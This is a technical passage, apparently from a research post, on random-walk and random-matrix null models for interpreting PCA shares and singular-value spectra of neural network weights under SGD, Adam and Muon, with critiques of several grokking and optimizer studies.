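The law holds only when the covariance of the noise has a rank far above the number of steps, so the noise must spread over many directions. The PC1 share is higher when the noise is less spread out, and reaches 100% when it lies along a single direction. Gradient noise concentrated in a few directions can therefore produce a high PC1 share without any learning. Another commenter on Vaintrob's post observed that the share tends to be at least 61% whatever the number of dimensions or steps.

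Momentum multiplies λ_k by 1/[1 + β² − 2β cos(πk/n)]. This factor is nearly constant for slow waves, so the leading components' shares of variance barely change in a long run. The factor matters when the window is short compared with the memory of the momentum. At β = 0.984 and 1,500 steps, a walk with no systematic motion has a PC1 share of about 68%.

Shrinking steps also raise the first principal component's share of the trajectory's variance. If the variance of the steps decays exponentially and the run lasts many decay times, the first component accounts for about 69% and the second for 13%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk with exponentially decaying steps resembled the trajectories of real models over a whole training run.

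Constant systematic motion adds a straight line, and PC1 largely follows it. Let r be the length of the run divided by the crossover time defined earlier, at which systematic motion and noise contribute equally to the squared distance. Then

PC1 share ≈ (0.608 + 0.493r) / (1 + 0.5r).

The share is about 74% at r = 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that, in the limit of a long run, the first component points along the mean step and the others behave like those of a walk whose mean step is zero.

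A quadratic bowl lowers the share of variance in the leading components. If each step removes a fraction α of the displacement from the minimum, the variance along component k is roughly proportional to 1/[(πk/n)² + α²]. The α² term flattens the spectrum by limiting the variance of the slowest waves. The size of this effect depends on αn, the number of relaxation times in the run. The table assumes that the walk has already reached its plateau and that all directions have the same curvature.

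| Relaxation times in the run | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| 0 (free walk) | 61% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 10% |

Most real bowls curve more steeply in some directions than in others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the flattest directions come to dominate the PCA after enough steps, even if there are few of them. The trajectory still behaves like a free random walk along those directions, which pushes the first component's share of the variance back toward 61%.

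A PC1 share of 61% does not prove that the movement is random. The derivation assumes only that the steps have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. A network that learned thirty unrelated things one after another, each by moving the same distance in a new direction, would also have a PC1 share of 61%.

### Comparisons with trained networks

The published version of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compares random walks with three models: a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the image classifier ResNet-50-v2 on ImageNet. In all three, the variances and projected paths resembled those of a random walk with a constant push. One NeurIPS reviewer had objected that the submitted paper examined only the sixth convolutional layer of the ResNet and asked for a small fully connected network.

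The linear classifier trained for 10,000 steps and reached 29.1% validation accuracy. Early in training, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the path's PCA spectrum had flattened except for the first component, and it looked more like the spectrum of a random walk in a bowl-shaped potential.

The ResNet trained for 150,000 steps and reached 71.46% accuracy. It has about 25 million weights, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein projected them onto 30,000 random directions. They then ran PCA on 1,500-step windows at the beginning, middle and end of training. The component variances generally matched the random-walk law, except that the first was too large, particularly at the end. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein took this excess to mean that the network moves in a consistent direction over long spans.

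Some of that excess probably comes from momentum, because the ResNet was trained with momentum and the reference curve was a walk without it. The ResNet's setting of 0.9842 gives the 68% calculated above for a 1,500-step window. Momentum at a fixed setting cannot explain why the first component grew toward the end, so systematic motion remains the likelier cause of that growth.

### High PC1 shares during grokking

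In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu used a random-walk null to argue that the weights move along an essentially one-dimensional path in grokking runs. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations on pairs of numbers modulo 97. Four grokked (addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b²), while the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never exceeded 78% test accuracy. Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and ran PCA on each matrix separately. In the grokking runs, PC1 held 68–83% of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the null.

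The paper does not explain how it generated its random walk. The follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes "synthetic trajectories with matched per-step displacement norms but randomized directions". If the first paper used the same method, its null model accounts for uneven step lengths, but not for weight decay, concentrated noise or correlations between steps.

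The number of standard deviations is a poor measure of the size of the effect. Each attention matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. For a free walk of that size with equal steps and equal noise in every entry, the PC1 share varies between simulations by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a share of 68% would be about 25 standard deviations above the null average. Xu's smaller numbers of standard deviations suggest a null with a higher average or a wider spread, which uneven steps could produce.

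The excess is modest. By the formula for constant systematic motion, a share of 68% corresponds to r = 0.5 and a share of 83% to r = 2.8. Systematic motion would then account for between a third and three-quarters of the final squared distance and noise for the rest, so the path would be far from one-dimensional.

The follow-up applied the same method to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task, it predicts how deeply nested each parenthesis in a string is. PC1 explained 70–90% of the variance in the grokking runs and only 15–30% in controls without weight decay. Xu says this matches the modular arithmetic results, but the earlier paper describes the PC1 shares of its no-decay controls as "moderately high".

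A free walk is a poor fit when the first component explains only 15–30% of the variance. A walk in a bowl would produce such shares if the run lasted about 5 to 13 relaxation times. The Dyck runs lasted about 20,000 steps, so the weights would have to relax in roughly 1,500 to 3,800 steps. That is possible, but without weight decay the loss would have to confine the weights in nearly every direction, including those where it is almost flat. Comparing the first two components would help test this, because the second has a quarter of the first's variance in a free walk but between about 60% and 85% of it in a bowl with these relaxation times.

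Run length can also distort the comparison. In the modular arithmetic study, training stopped soon after a network grokked, usually within 4,000 steps, but the other runs could continue for up to 200,000. A confined walk's PC1 share falls as the run gets longer, while a free walk's does not depend on run length. A fair comparison would use windows of equal length.

### A null model with weight decay alone

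Xu's grokking runs used the AdamW optimizer, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999. If nothing else happened, the weights after t steps would be

W_t = 0.999ᵗ W₀.

After 2,900 steps, about when the modular addition network grokked, the weights would have shrunk to 5.5% of their initial values. All the checkpoints would lie on the straight line from W₀ to the origin, so PC1 would explain 100% of the variance even if the network had learned nothing.

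Adding noise makes the null model more realistic. *Early-Warning Signals* gives a largest singular value of 1.39 for a Dyck network's 128 × 128 query matrix at initialization. A random matrix with the same largest singular value has a Frobenius norm of about 7.9. Suppose every weight decays and also takes an independent random step, with a typical size of either the learning rate (0.001) or half of it. The predicted PC1 share from the start of training is as follows.

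| Steps | Random steps of 0.001 | Random steps of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 89% |
| 2,900 | 64% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 19% | 45% |

At 2,900 steps, the two columns bracket the 68–83% that Xu measured. Decay and noise alone could therefore account for the reported shares.

The two non-grokking operations do not rule this out, because they had the same weight decay. According to a figure caption in the modular arithmetic paper, all the operations exceeded the random-walk null by more than 5 standard deviations, so a high share is not specific to grokking and occurs where weight decay is present. Controls without decay cannot separate the two explanations.

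The non-grokking runs could still be evidence that decay is not the only cause. Over 200,000 steps, the initial weights shrink only during the first few percent of the run, and the null predicts a PC1 share of 2–7%. A share above 61% over the whole run would need another source of steady motion. The published range does not show whether the non-grokking runs have a share that high, because the abstract gives 68–83% for all 36 experimental conditions, while the results section gives it only for the grokking ones.

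Decay may also explain a difference between tasks. On Dyck, the PC1 share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87% to 52%. Xu dates grokking in that run to step 2,900 and concludes that the share fell before the network grokked. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network grokked. Xu suggests that the encoder in the SCAN network, the half that reads the command, consolidates first.

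Under the null model, the share peaks after about one decay time, 1/(learning rate × weight decay), and then falls. The decay time for the Dyck run is 1,000 steps, so the share peaks well before step 2,900. The SCAN runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, which gives a decay time of 10,000 steps, and they grokked before then, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. The null model therefore predicts that the share is falling at grokking on Dyck and rising on SCAN, as Xu observed, without assuming any difference in what the networks were learning.

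The order of events on Dyck also depends on the definition of grokking. Step 2,900 is when test accuracy had reached 98% and stayed there for three evaluations. A later table in the same paper instead uses the first step with at least 95% accuracy, which for the same random seed was step 600, when the PC1 share peaked.

Researchers could test directly whether decay produces the high share of variance by measuring the cosine between the first component and the initial matrix W₀. If it does, the cosine should be close to 1 or −1. They could also remove the part of each checkpoint that lies along W₀ and repeat the PCA.

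Xu's interventions give another reason not to equate variance with importance. From step 500, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside a 16-dimensional subspace built from the leading components. At 75% suppression, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later, while protecting a random subspace instead changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. At full suppression, none of the 12 runs grokked, and grokking also failed when a random subspace of the same size was protected. The experiment preserved motion along the leading directions and removed the rest, so it shows that grokking needs movement outside them. Xu instead takes the result as evidence that motion along the leading directions is necessary.

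### Shuffling the real steps

A better null would keep more of the real trajectory than its step lengths. One commenter on Vaintrob's post proposed a permutation test, which compares the real components with those of shuffled data. Shuffling whole checkpoints leaves the components unchanged, because PCA does not depend on their order. Shuffling each weight's values separately removes the dependence of each value on the previous one, so even a pure random walk would look highly significant.

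Shuffling the steps avoids both problems. The researcher takes the differences between successive checkpoints, puts them in random order and adds them up again. The new path has the same step lengths and directions as the original, and it starts and ends in the same places. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of PC1 shares to compare with the original path's share.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) shows why such a null is useful. The researchers froze a language model's weights and optimized a single input vector until the model could reproduce a text from it. They then lengthened the text one token at a time and recorded the vector at each stage. Across several model families, 30 to 100 principal components explained 99% of the variance of these paths, in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. The researchers describe the paths as low-dimensional but note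 that the full set of good solutions is not.

A free walk needs 57 to 60 components for paths of these lengths.

| Model | Average stages | Components for 99%, measured | Free walk with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 83 | 60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 | 50 | 59 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 | 31 | 57 |

The Llama paths were less concentrated than a random walk. In one path of 1,000 stages, the first two components held 65.7% of the variance, compared with 76% for a free walk. The SmolLM2 and Gemma paths were more concentrated, but the comparison with a random walk assumes equal steps. Tarasov and colleagues describe a "dwell-and-leap" pattern, in which some tokens need far more optimization than others. A few long leaps can dominate the variance and reduce the number of components needed to explain it. A step-shuffled null has the same step sizes,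 so it can show whether the leaps alone account for the lower component counts.

Shuffling the steps doesn't detect steady motion in a constant direction. Such motion looks the same in any order, so the PC1 share of a straight path stays at 100%. Reversing randomly chosen steps removes this net movement while keeping the length and axis of each step.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
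|---|---|---|
| Random directions, matched lengths | Step lengths | Preferred directions, net movement, order |
| Shuffled steps | Step lengths and directions, net movement | Order |
| Random reversals | Step lengths and axes | Most net movement, correlations between steps |

Weight decay produces a PC1 share high enough to reject the random-direction and random-reversal nulls, but not the step-shuffling null. A path that turns gradually from one direction to another can differ from its shuffled versions, because shuffling mixes early and late directions. However, either learning or a change in the balance between gradient and decay could cause the turn.

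## What Adam and Muon do to updates made of noise

The null models described so far take the length of each step as given, but the optimizer sets that length. In plain SGD, weak noise gives short steps. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon, a newer alternative for weight matrices, both rescale the gradient, so they can turn very weak noise into full-sized steps.

### Adam's walk of η√D

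For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then moves the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε). The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. It also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in a run.

Suppose the gradient is pure noise, with mean zero, typical size s and no correlation between steps. Then v settles near s², and if ε is negligible, each step is about −η·m/s. Making the noise a thousand times weaker shrinks m and s by the same factor, so the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, lists this insensitivity to the scale of the gradient among its properties.

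Each gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1 and then fades, contributing 0.09 at the next step, 0.081 at the one after, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so a single gradient g eventually moves the weight by η·g/s in total. After D steps, the weight has received D independent pushes with a typical size of η, and its typical displacement is

η√D.

With η = 0.0003 and D = 1,000, this is 0.0003 × √1,000, or about 0.0095 per weight. A weight pushed in the same direction at every step would move about 0.3.

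As in SGD, momentum shrinks individual steps but makes neighboring ones more alike. Here the typical step shrinks to η√[(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)], or 0.23η, but neighboring steps have a correlation of 0.9, so the typical net displacement over 1,000 steps is within about 0.5% of what it would be without momentum.

The original Adam paper also describes a form of "automatic annealing", in which steps shrink near an optimum because the signal-to-noise ratio falls. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) similarly describes Adam's steps as shrinking when gradients fluctuate widely. Under pure noise, however, the steps shrink only to 0.23η and stay there until someone lowers the learning rate.

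In a 768 × 768 matrix, a wander of 0.0095 per weight over 1,000 steps of noise gives an accumulated update with a norm of 7.3. If the initial weights have a typical size of 0.02, that is almost half the matrix's initial norm of 15.4. Weight decay λ eventually stops this growth at a typical size of √(η/2λ) per weight. With λ = 0.1 that is 0.039, but the weights take tens of thousands of steps to reach that size.

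For a single weight with a weak mean gradient μ, the systematic displacement is about ηDμ/s, which overtakes the noise at D = (s/μ)², as in plain SGD. Adam differs from SGD in the sum of squared distances over many weights. It gives every weight the same noise drift, so a weight with a tiny gradient adds as much noise to the total as one with a large gradient.

The η√D formula fails when gradients are small compared with ε. *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) shows that a single gradient of size A, followed by zeros, moves a weight by at most ηA/ε in total. For steady noise of size s, the length of the walk is multiplied by s/(s + ε), so noise of size 10⁻⁹ produces about 9% of η√D. The formula also fails when gradients are rare. If ε is negligible, an isolated gradient of any size moves a weight by about 32η at the usual settings. A weight that receives a gradient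 once in 10,000 steps, such as one for a rare word, therefore wanders about 0.32η√D.

In plain SGD, the corresponding distance is ηs√D, which shrinks with the noise. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured the noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, and found that the average size of the noise was proportional to the size of the gradient. If this relation persists, SGD's noise drift fades as the gradients shrink, while Adam's gradually returns to full strength. Adam's recovery is slow because v averages over many past steps. After a sudden tenfold drop in gradient size, Adam's updates also shrink tenfold, then take about 4,600 steps to recover to 70% of their former length.

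### Muon's flat steps

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It adds up gradients with momentum,

B ← βB + G,

and then splits B into its singular directions and strengths, B = USVᵀ. The strengths are the entries of the diagonal matrix S. Muon discards them and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, so every nonzero singular value of the step equals η. In practice it uses a fast approximation. The version that Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, describe spreads the values between about half and one and a half times the target.

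An n × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation s almost always has full rank, and its singular values range from near zero to about 2s√n. One Muon step sets them all to the same value, which does not depend on s. The update then has the highest possible effective rank and stable rank, even though it contains no information about the data. A full-rank update with equal singular values is therefore not evidence that the network is learning in many directions.

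The flatness disappears when many such steps add up, because independent steps partly cancel, by different amounts in different directions. Ignoring momentum, the singular values of the sum after D steps range from near zero to about 2η√D, as for an ordinary random matrix. The stable rank falls from n to about n/4.

The studies below define effective rank using the entropy of either the singular values or their squares. For a square random matrix, the effective rank is about 0.81n with the singular values and 0.61n with their squares. When n = 768, these are 618 and 466, so the choice of definition alone can look like a large difference between experiments.

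Independent noise accumulates to the same spectral shape under Adam and Muon, but the two optimizers differ when the noise is concentrated in certain directions. For example, if the noise in a 768 × 768 matrix is ten times stronger along 8 directions than along the other 760, those 8 directions hold 51% of the noise variance. Plain SGD preserves this share in the accumulated update. Adam also keeps it at roughly half if each strong direction involves many weights, because Adam rescales the update to each weight, not the update along each direction. Muon reduces the share to about 1%, because each of its steps has the same strength in all 768 directions.

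Under Adam, pure noise can put the whole accumulated update into a single singular value. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) proves that if every gradient is a multiple of one fixed rank-one matrix, Adam's updates also stay rank one, even when the multiples are random with mean zero. In a 768 × 768 matrix with the settings used above, the single singular value would be about 7.3, while independent noise with the same total size has a largest singular value of about 0.53. Muon's updates would also have rank one here, because Muon equalizes only the nonzero singular values.

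Momentum averages the gradients, which shortens steps made of noise. Adam applies the shortened average, but Muon restores it to full length. Because neighboring Muon steps are still correlated, pure independent noise at β = 0.95 carries the weights about 5.5 times as far as it would without momentum. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) derives a momentum factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β), or 0.026, for the noise variance in one step. The derivation assumes that the noise is small compared with the gradient, so it does not apply to a gradient that is all noise.

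The table shows how far one weight in an n × n matrix typically moves under independent noise. The Muon column uses β = 0.95 and a common scaling that multiplies each step by 0.2√n.

| | Plain SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ηs | 0.23η | 0.2η |
| After D steps | ηs√D | η√D | about 1.1η√D |
| Noise ten times weaker | A tenth of the distance | Same distance | Same distance |
| Noise concentrated in a few directions | Stays concentrated | Often stays concentrated | Spreads out, if the noise has full rank |

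### Comparisons of trained weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million weights using Adam and Muon, from ten random seeds. They measured how evenly the squared singular values of the weight matrices were spread, focusing on the attention value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers. Muon's weights were more isotropic (more evenly spread across directions) from the start of training, and they varied little between seeds, much less than Adam's.

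They interpret the even spectrum as a sign of richer features. In the version of the model with ordinary feed-forward layers, Muon also had the lower validation loss after 10,000 steps, 3.57 against 3.92. But Muon's update rule would also produce an even spectrum this early in training from concentrated noise. Their own theory also suggests that the update rule evens out the spectrum. In a one-layer model that starts from zero, a single Muon step has nearly equal singular values. A step that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, a simplified form of Adam, can have a smallest singular value no more than a quarter of the largest.

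Beneventano and colleagues found the same difference in a language model with 124 million weights after 5,000 steps. In one attention projection, the effective rank was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW, and the average entropy gap across layers was 0.38 nats (natural-log units). These figures come from one seed. By the same definition of entropy, a square matrix of independent noise falls only 0.22 nats below a perfectly flat spectrum. No spectrum can have higher entropy than a flat one, so AdamW's weights must have been at least 0.38 nats below flat on average, which makes them more concentrated than independent noise. Either learning or concentrated gradient noise could explain this.

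They also compared a small language model trained on Shakespeare with a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, using three seeds for each. AdamW lost stable rank on language but not on vision, while Muon kept its stable rank high on both. Muon had the better validation loss on language, but AdamW performed better on vision.

In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) tested three networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. Muon improved accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, and the weights it trained had higher stable and effective ranks in most layers. They do not claim that the higher ranks caused the improvement.

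Goyal and Ramkumar came closer to separating the two. They built versions of Muon that equalize only the singular values above or below a chosen threshold. In a 12-layer language model, AdamW sharply reduced the effective rank of the weights but still reached a loss of 3.40 with a gradual warmup of the learning rate. Some of the modified versions kept the high rank of ordinary Muon but did no better than AdamW, so a high weight rank was evidently not enough for good performance.

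Their results also bear on whether Muon mainly amplifies noise. Equalizing all but the few largest singular values gave a loss within 0.03 of Muon's 3.28, although the amplified part held at most 13% of the momentum's squared size. They conclude that the small singular values "are not noise". The result shows that the directions with small singular values contain something useful, but noise could still make up most of each step, as in the earlier example of a weak but constant mean update.

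The norm of the weights also grows at different rates under SGD and Muon. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) analyzes networks whose loss does not change when a weight matrix is multiplied by a positive number. In such a network, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and its size is proportional to 1/‖W‖. With learning rate η, each SGD step has length ηC/‖W‖, where C depends only on the direction of the weights. By Pythagoras, the step adds η²C²/‖W‖² to the squared norm. If C stays roughly constant, the norm eventually grows as t^(1/4). Muon removes the factor 1/‖W‖, so its steps have a constant length, and the norm grows as t^(1/2) if they too are perpendicular to the weights. Between steps 10,000 and 1,000,000, the norm would grow about threefold under SGD and tenfold under Muon.

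This argument uses only the length of the steps and their angle to the weights, so it applies equally to signal and noise. Faster norm growth under Muon is therefore not a sign of faster learning. Li checked the angle in 24 matrices from a single nanoGPT checkpoint and found average cosines within a few thousandths of zero. This supports the assumption that steps are perpendicular to the weights at that point in training, but it does not test the growth rates.

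None of these five studies included a noise-only arm, in which the same optimizer receives gradient noise with no mean gradient. Goyal and Ramkumar compared individual updates with a random rotation and found that every optimizer put more of its update into the weight matrix's existing singular directions than a random update would. This comparison is a useful baseline for one step, but it does not predict the spectrum after thousands of steps. The studies show that the optimizer affects the spectrum, but not how much of the difference between optimizers depends on what the network learns.

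### Weights that become negative on random data

Systematic motion can also come from the architecture. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained a five-layer network on inputs and targets drawn independently from a normal distribution, so there was no relationship between them to learn. The average weight still became negative in the later layers. This happened with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and with the smoother GELU and SiLU. Shvetsov and colleagues call this "weight drift", but in the terms used here it is systematic motion.

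This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative. At initialization, the network's output is unrelated to the target, so on average any output adds to the error, and making the active neurons less active reduces that error. The expected gradient with respect to a positive input to a ReLU neuron is therefore positive, and gradient descent pushes that input down. The gradient for each incoming weight is the input's gradient times the activity of the previous layer, which is also never negative, so the weights move down together. The first layer's weights don't do this because its inputs are the data, which is centered on zero.

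The effect is strongest in the first few iterations, when the loss is largest, and the negative offset then persists. Momentum and a higher learning rate both speed it up. With ReLU, the shift was larger in earlier layers, except the first, which is exempt. It also occurred in networks trained on real images and audio. The exception was a ResNet with batch normalization, which centers the signals and so disrupts the mechanism.

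A shared shift of this kind can easily look like a learned direction in the spectrum. If the average change across an m × n matrix is a, the largest singular value of the accumulated update is at least |a|√(mn). For a 768 × 768 matrix with an average change of −0.001, that is at least 0.77. Adam's noise walk over 1,000 steps moves each weight about nine times as far, but the largest singular value of independent noise of that size is only 0.53. The shift would therefore produce a singular value above the noise bulk, even though it is nearly invisible in any single weight.

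Random targets remove the relationship between inputs and targets but leave a nonzero mean gradient, which moves the weights. This run is therefore not noise-only, and a null model built only from zero-mean noise would miss the effect.

### Heavy tails without gradient noise

In some trained networks, the large singular values form a heavy tail that falls off roughly as a power law, rather than a few separate outliers. Earlier evidence suggested that the choice of optimizer affects whether such tails appear, though many researchers have attributed them to the noise of SGD. In an experiment in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), training with SGD produced one outlier, while training with Adam produced a heavy tail and a lower test error (0.087 against 0.108). A few large Adam steps followed by small SGD steps also produced a heavy tail.

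In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) then removed minibatch noise by training the first layer of a two-layer network on the full dataset at every step. Each target was the output of a "teacher", a simple function of a single direction in the input, plus a random error that stayed fixed for each example. The layer's weights formed a 1,500 × 1,000 matrix whose spectrum initially followed the Marchenko–Pastur law.

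One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged. An outlier appeared only at a rate of about 2,000, whereas with Adam a rate of 1 was enough. Adam's rescaling explains much of the difference. If the first gradient is close to rank one, Adam's step at learning rate η has a singular value of about η√(1,500 × 1,000), or 1,225 at η = 1, while the bulk of the initial spectrum ends near 70.

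With further large steps, the outlier and the bulk interacted until the spectrum became heavy-tailed. This took about 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, but up to 10,000 at 0.1. Within a certain range of learning rates, the networks with heavy tails also generalized well. The experiment shows that gradient noise is not necessary for a heavy tail, but it does not show that heavy tails arise without learning, because the teacher's signal was present throughout.

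Liu's *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times* extended the work to 330 full-batch runs and recorded when each spectrum first met a set of criteria for a heavy tail. The time taken was roughly proportional to the input dimension to the power 0.77 and to the initial gap between outlier and bulk to the power −0.63. Adam and AdamW gave similar results. Plain gradient descent never met the criteria at the settings tested. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, did not meet them either, so normalizing each weight's step was not enough to produce a heavy tail in these runs. The runs with the heaviest tails did not always have the lowest test error.

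Liu (2026), in *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset*, derives a waiting-time law of the same form for a simplified Gaussian model of training. The theorem needs assumptions about the gradients because Adam's update rule alone does not guarantee a heavy tail. For plain SGD, *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with separate outliers caused by the teacher. The spectral shape therefore depends on the optimizer and the gradients together.

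Liu's theorem paper also compares weight matrices from two trained language models, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with copies whose entries are randomly shuffled. The large singular values of the real matrices showed structure that the shuffled copies lacked, so the values of the weights alone, without their arrangement, don't explain it. The optimizer could still be the source of the structure, because shuffling the finished weights also destroys any pattern that Adam's updates created.

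To test for learned structure, researchers need to compare the spectrum with that of a null run under the same optimizer. The null run should have the same matrix shapes, initialization, momentum, weight decay and learning-rate schedule, and its noise should have the same concentration across directions as the real gradient noise. If the null run used independent noise instead, a concentrated AdamW spectrum could be mistaken for learned structure when the optimizer had only preserved the shape of the noise. Under Muon, learning in a few directions can leave a nearly flat spectrum that looks like noise.

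## Random-matrix references for accumulated updates

A null run takes as much computation as the training run it imitates, but random-matrix theory gives a reference for the spectrum without any training. If the entries of a large matrix are independent noise, its singular values depend almost entirely on its shape and the typical size of its entries, so a researcher can calculate the range the singular values should fill.

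### The noise edge and the detection threshold

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n. Let its entries be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. When the matrix is large, its squared singular values x follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

density of x = √[(x₊ − x)(x − x₋)] / (2πs²nx),

where x₋ = s²(√m − √n)² and x₊ = s²(√m + √n)² are the ends of the band. The square root of x₊ is the noise edge, the largest singular value that noise should produce:

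noise edge = s(√m + √n).

The entries don't have to follow a bell curve, but extreme values must be rare.

Now suppose that training adds a rank-one signal, a change of strength θ that maps one input direction to one output direction. If the noise is independent of the signal, an outlier appears only when

θ > s(mn)^(1/4).

Above this threshold, the largest singular value is

√[(θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)] / θ.

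It exceeds θ because the leading singular vectors tilt toward noise that happens to reinforce the signal.

The square case shows where the threshold comes from. Let φ(y) be the average of y/(y² − σᵢ²) over the singular values σᵢ of the noise alone. Solving for the singular vectors of noise plus signal shows that a value y outside the band must satisfy φ(y) = 1/θ. For Marchenko–Pastur noise,

φ(y) = [y − √(y² − 4s²n)] / (2s²n),

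and the solution is y = θ + s²n/θ. As y falls toward the edge, φ rises to a maximum of 1/(s√n). If θ is below s√n, the equation would need φ to exceed this maximum, so it has no solution and no outlier appears.

In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with s = 0.03, the noise has a Frobenius norm of 30, the edge is at 1.90 and the threshold is 0.95. A signal with θ = 2 produces a singular value of 2.45, above the edge, but raises the total distance by only 0.2%, from 30 to 30.07.

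| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine between observed and true direction | Increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.32 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5.18 | 0.98 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 10.09 | 0.995 | 5.4% |

The largest singular value of pure noise varies by only about 0.008 from one random matrix to the next, so 2.45 is far outside its range. The increase in distance is much harder to use, because an error of 0.2% in the estimate of s would hide it.

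The spectrum also reveals a signal earlier in training. In the earlier model of a constant mean update of length μ and independent noise of length σ, suppose that the mean update is rank one. The signal then passes the threshold at

t = (σ/μ)² / √(mn),

which is √(mn) times earlier than the crossover in distance. If σ/μ = 100, the crossover comes at step 10,000, but in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix the signal passes the detection threshold at step 10. By about step 44, it stands out as clearly as in the example above while contributing only 0.4% of the squared distance. This advantage disappears if the mean update spreads over many directions.

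Signals below the threshold can still matter. Ten separate signals of strength 0.9 would add about twice as much squared distance as a single signal of strength 2, yet none would produce an outlier. Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, found a similar pattern in Muon's momentum matrices while training the 70-million-weight Pythia model. About 94–97% of the singular values were below the estimated noise edge, but their directions, taken together, aligned positively with an independently sampled gradient in every matrix they analyzed. A direction whose singular value lies inside the noise band may therefore still contain signal.

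### Three ways to set the band

Researchers usually take the value of s in these formulas from the initial matrix, a fit to the trained spectrum, or a shuffled copy of the trained matrix.

The programmer chose the spread of the initial matrix's entries, so it does not need to be estimated. But the threshold formula requires the learned change to be independent of the initial matrix, and it is not. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, write a trained matrix as the initial one plus a sum of outer products. Each product combines a layer's inputs with the errors sent back to it, and both depend on the initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues therefore derived a different condition for when an outlier appears, one that accounts for this dependence.

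In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the initial band stayed in place while outliers left it, and networks of different widths behaved similarly. On ImageNet and in GPT-style language models, training changed the band itself. Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs, since tasks with many outputs can produce too many learned directions to appear as a few outliers. For such networks, a departure from the initial band shows that the matrix has changed, but looking only at outliers can miss much of what the network has learned.

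The fitted-bulk method estimates s from the trained matrix by fitting the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the main part of the spectrum, and it treats values beyond the curve's edge as signal. This works with a single published checkpoint, but the fit may absorb learned changes. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues fitted the bulk repeatedly while training a small GPT with about 210,000 weights. In the key matrices, which help decide where attention goes, the fitted variance reached up to about three times its initial value, and 15–25% of the spectrum lay in a tail outside the curve. They suggest that the bulk may have widened because the smaller singular values became more random. Learning spread over many directions could also widen it.

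*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) splits each trained matrix into a random part and a low-rank signal, but describes the split as a modeling device rather than a fact about trained networks.

Shuffling puts the entries of a trained matrix in random positions. The shuffled copy keeps the original's mean, variance and extreme entries but loses the patterns shared across its rows and columns. In the example above, a signal of strength 2 spread over the whole matrix changes a typical entry by only 0.002. Shuffling scatters these changes, which lowers the largest singular value from 2.45 to 1.90.

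Comparing a matrix with its shuffled copy can miss two kinds of signal, because shuffling preserves the outlier each produces. If all the signal's strength is in one entry of size 2, moving that entry leaves the outlier at about 2.45. The same happens if every entry shifts by +0.002, because reordering the entries doesn't change a uniform shift.

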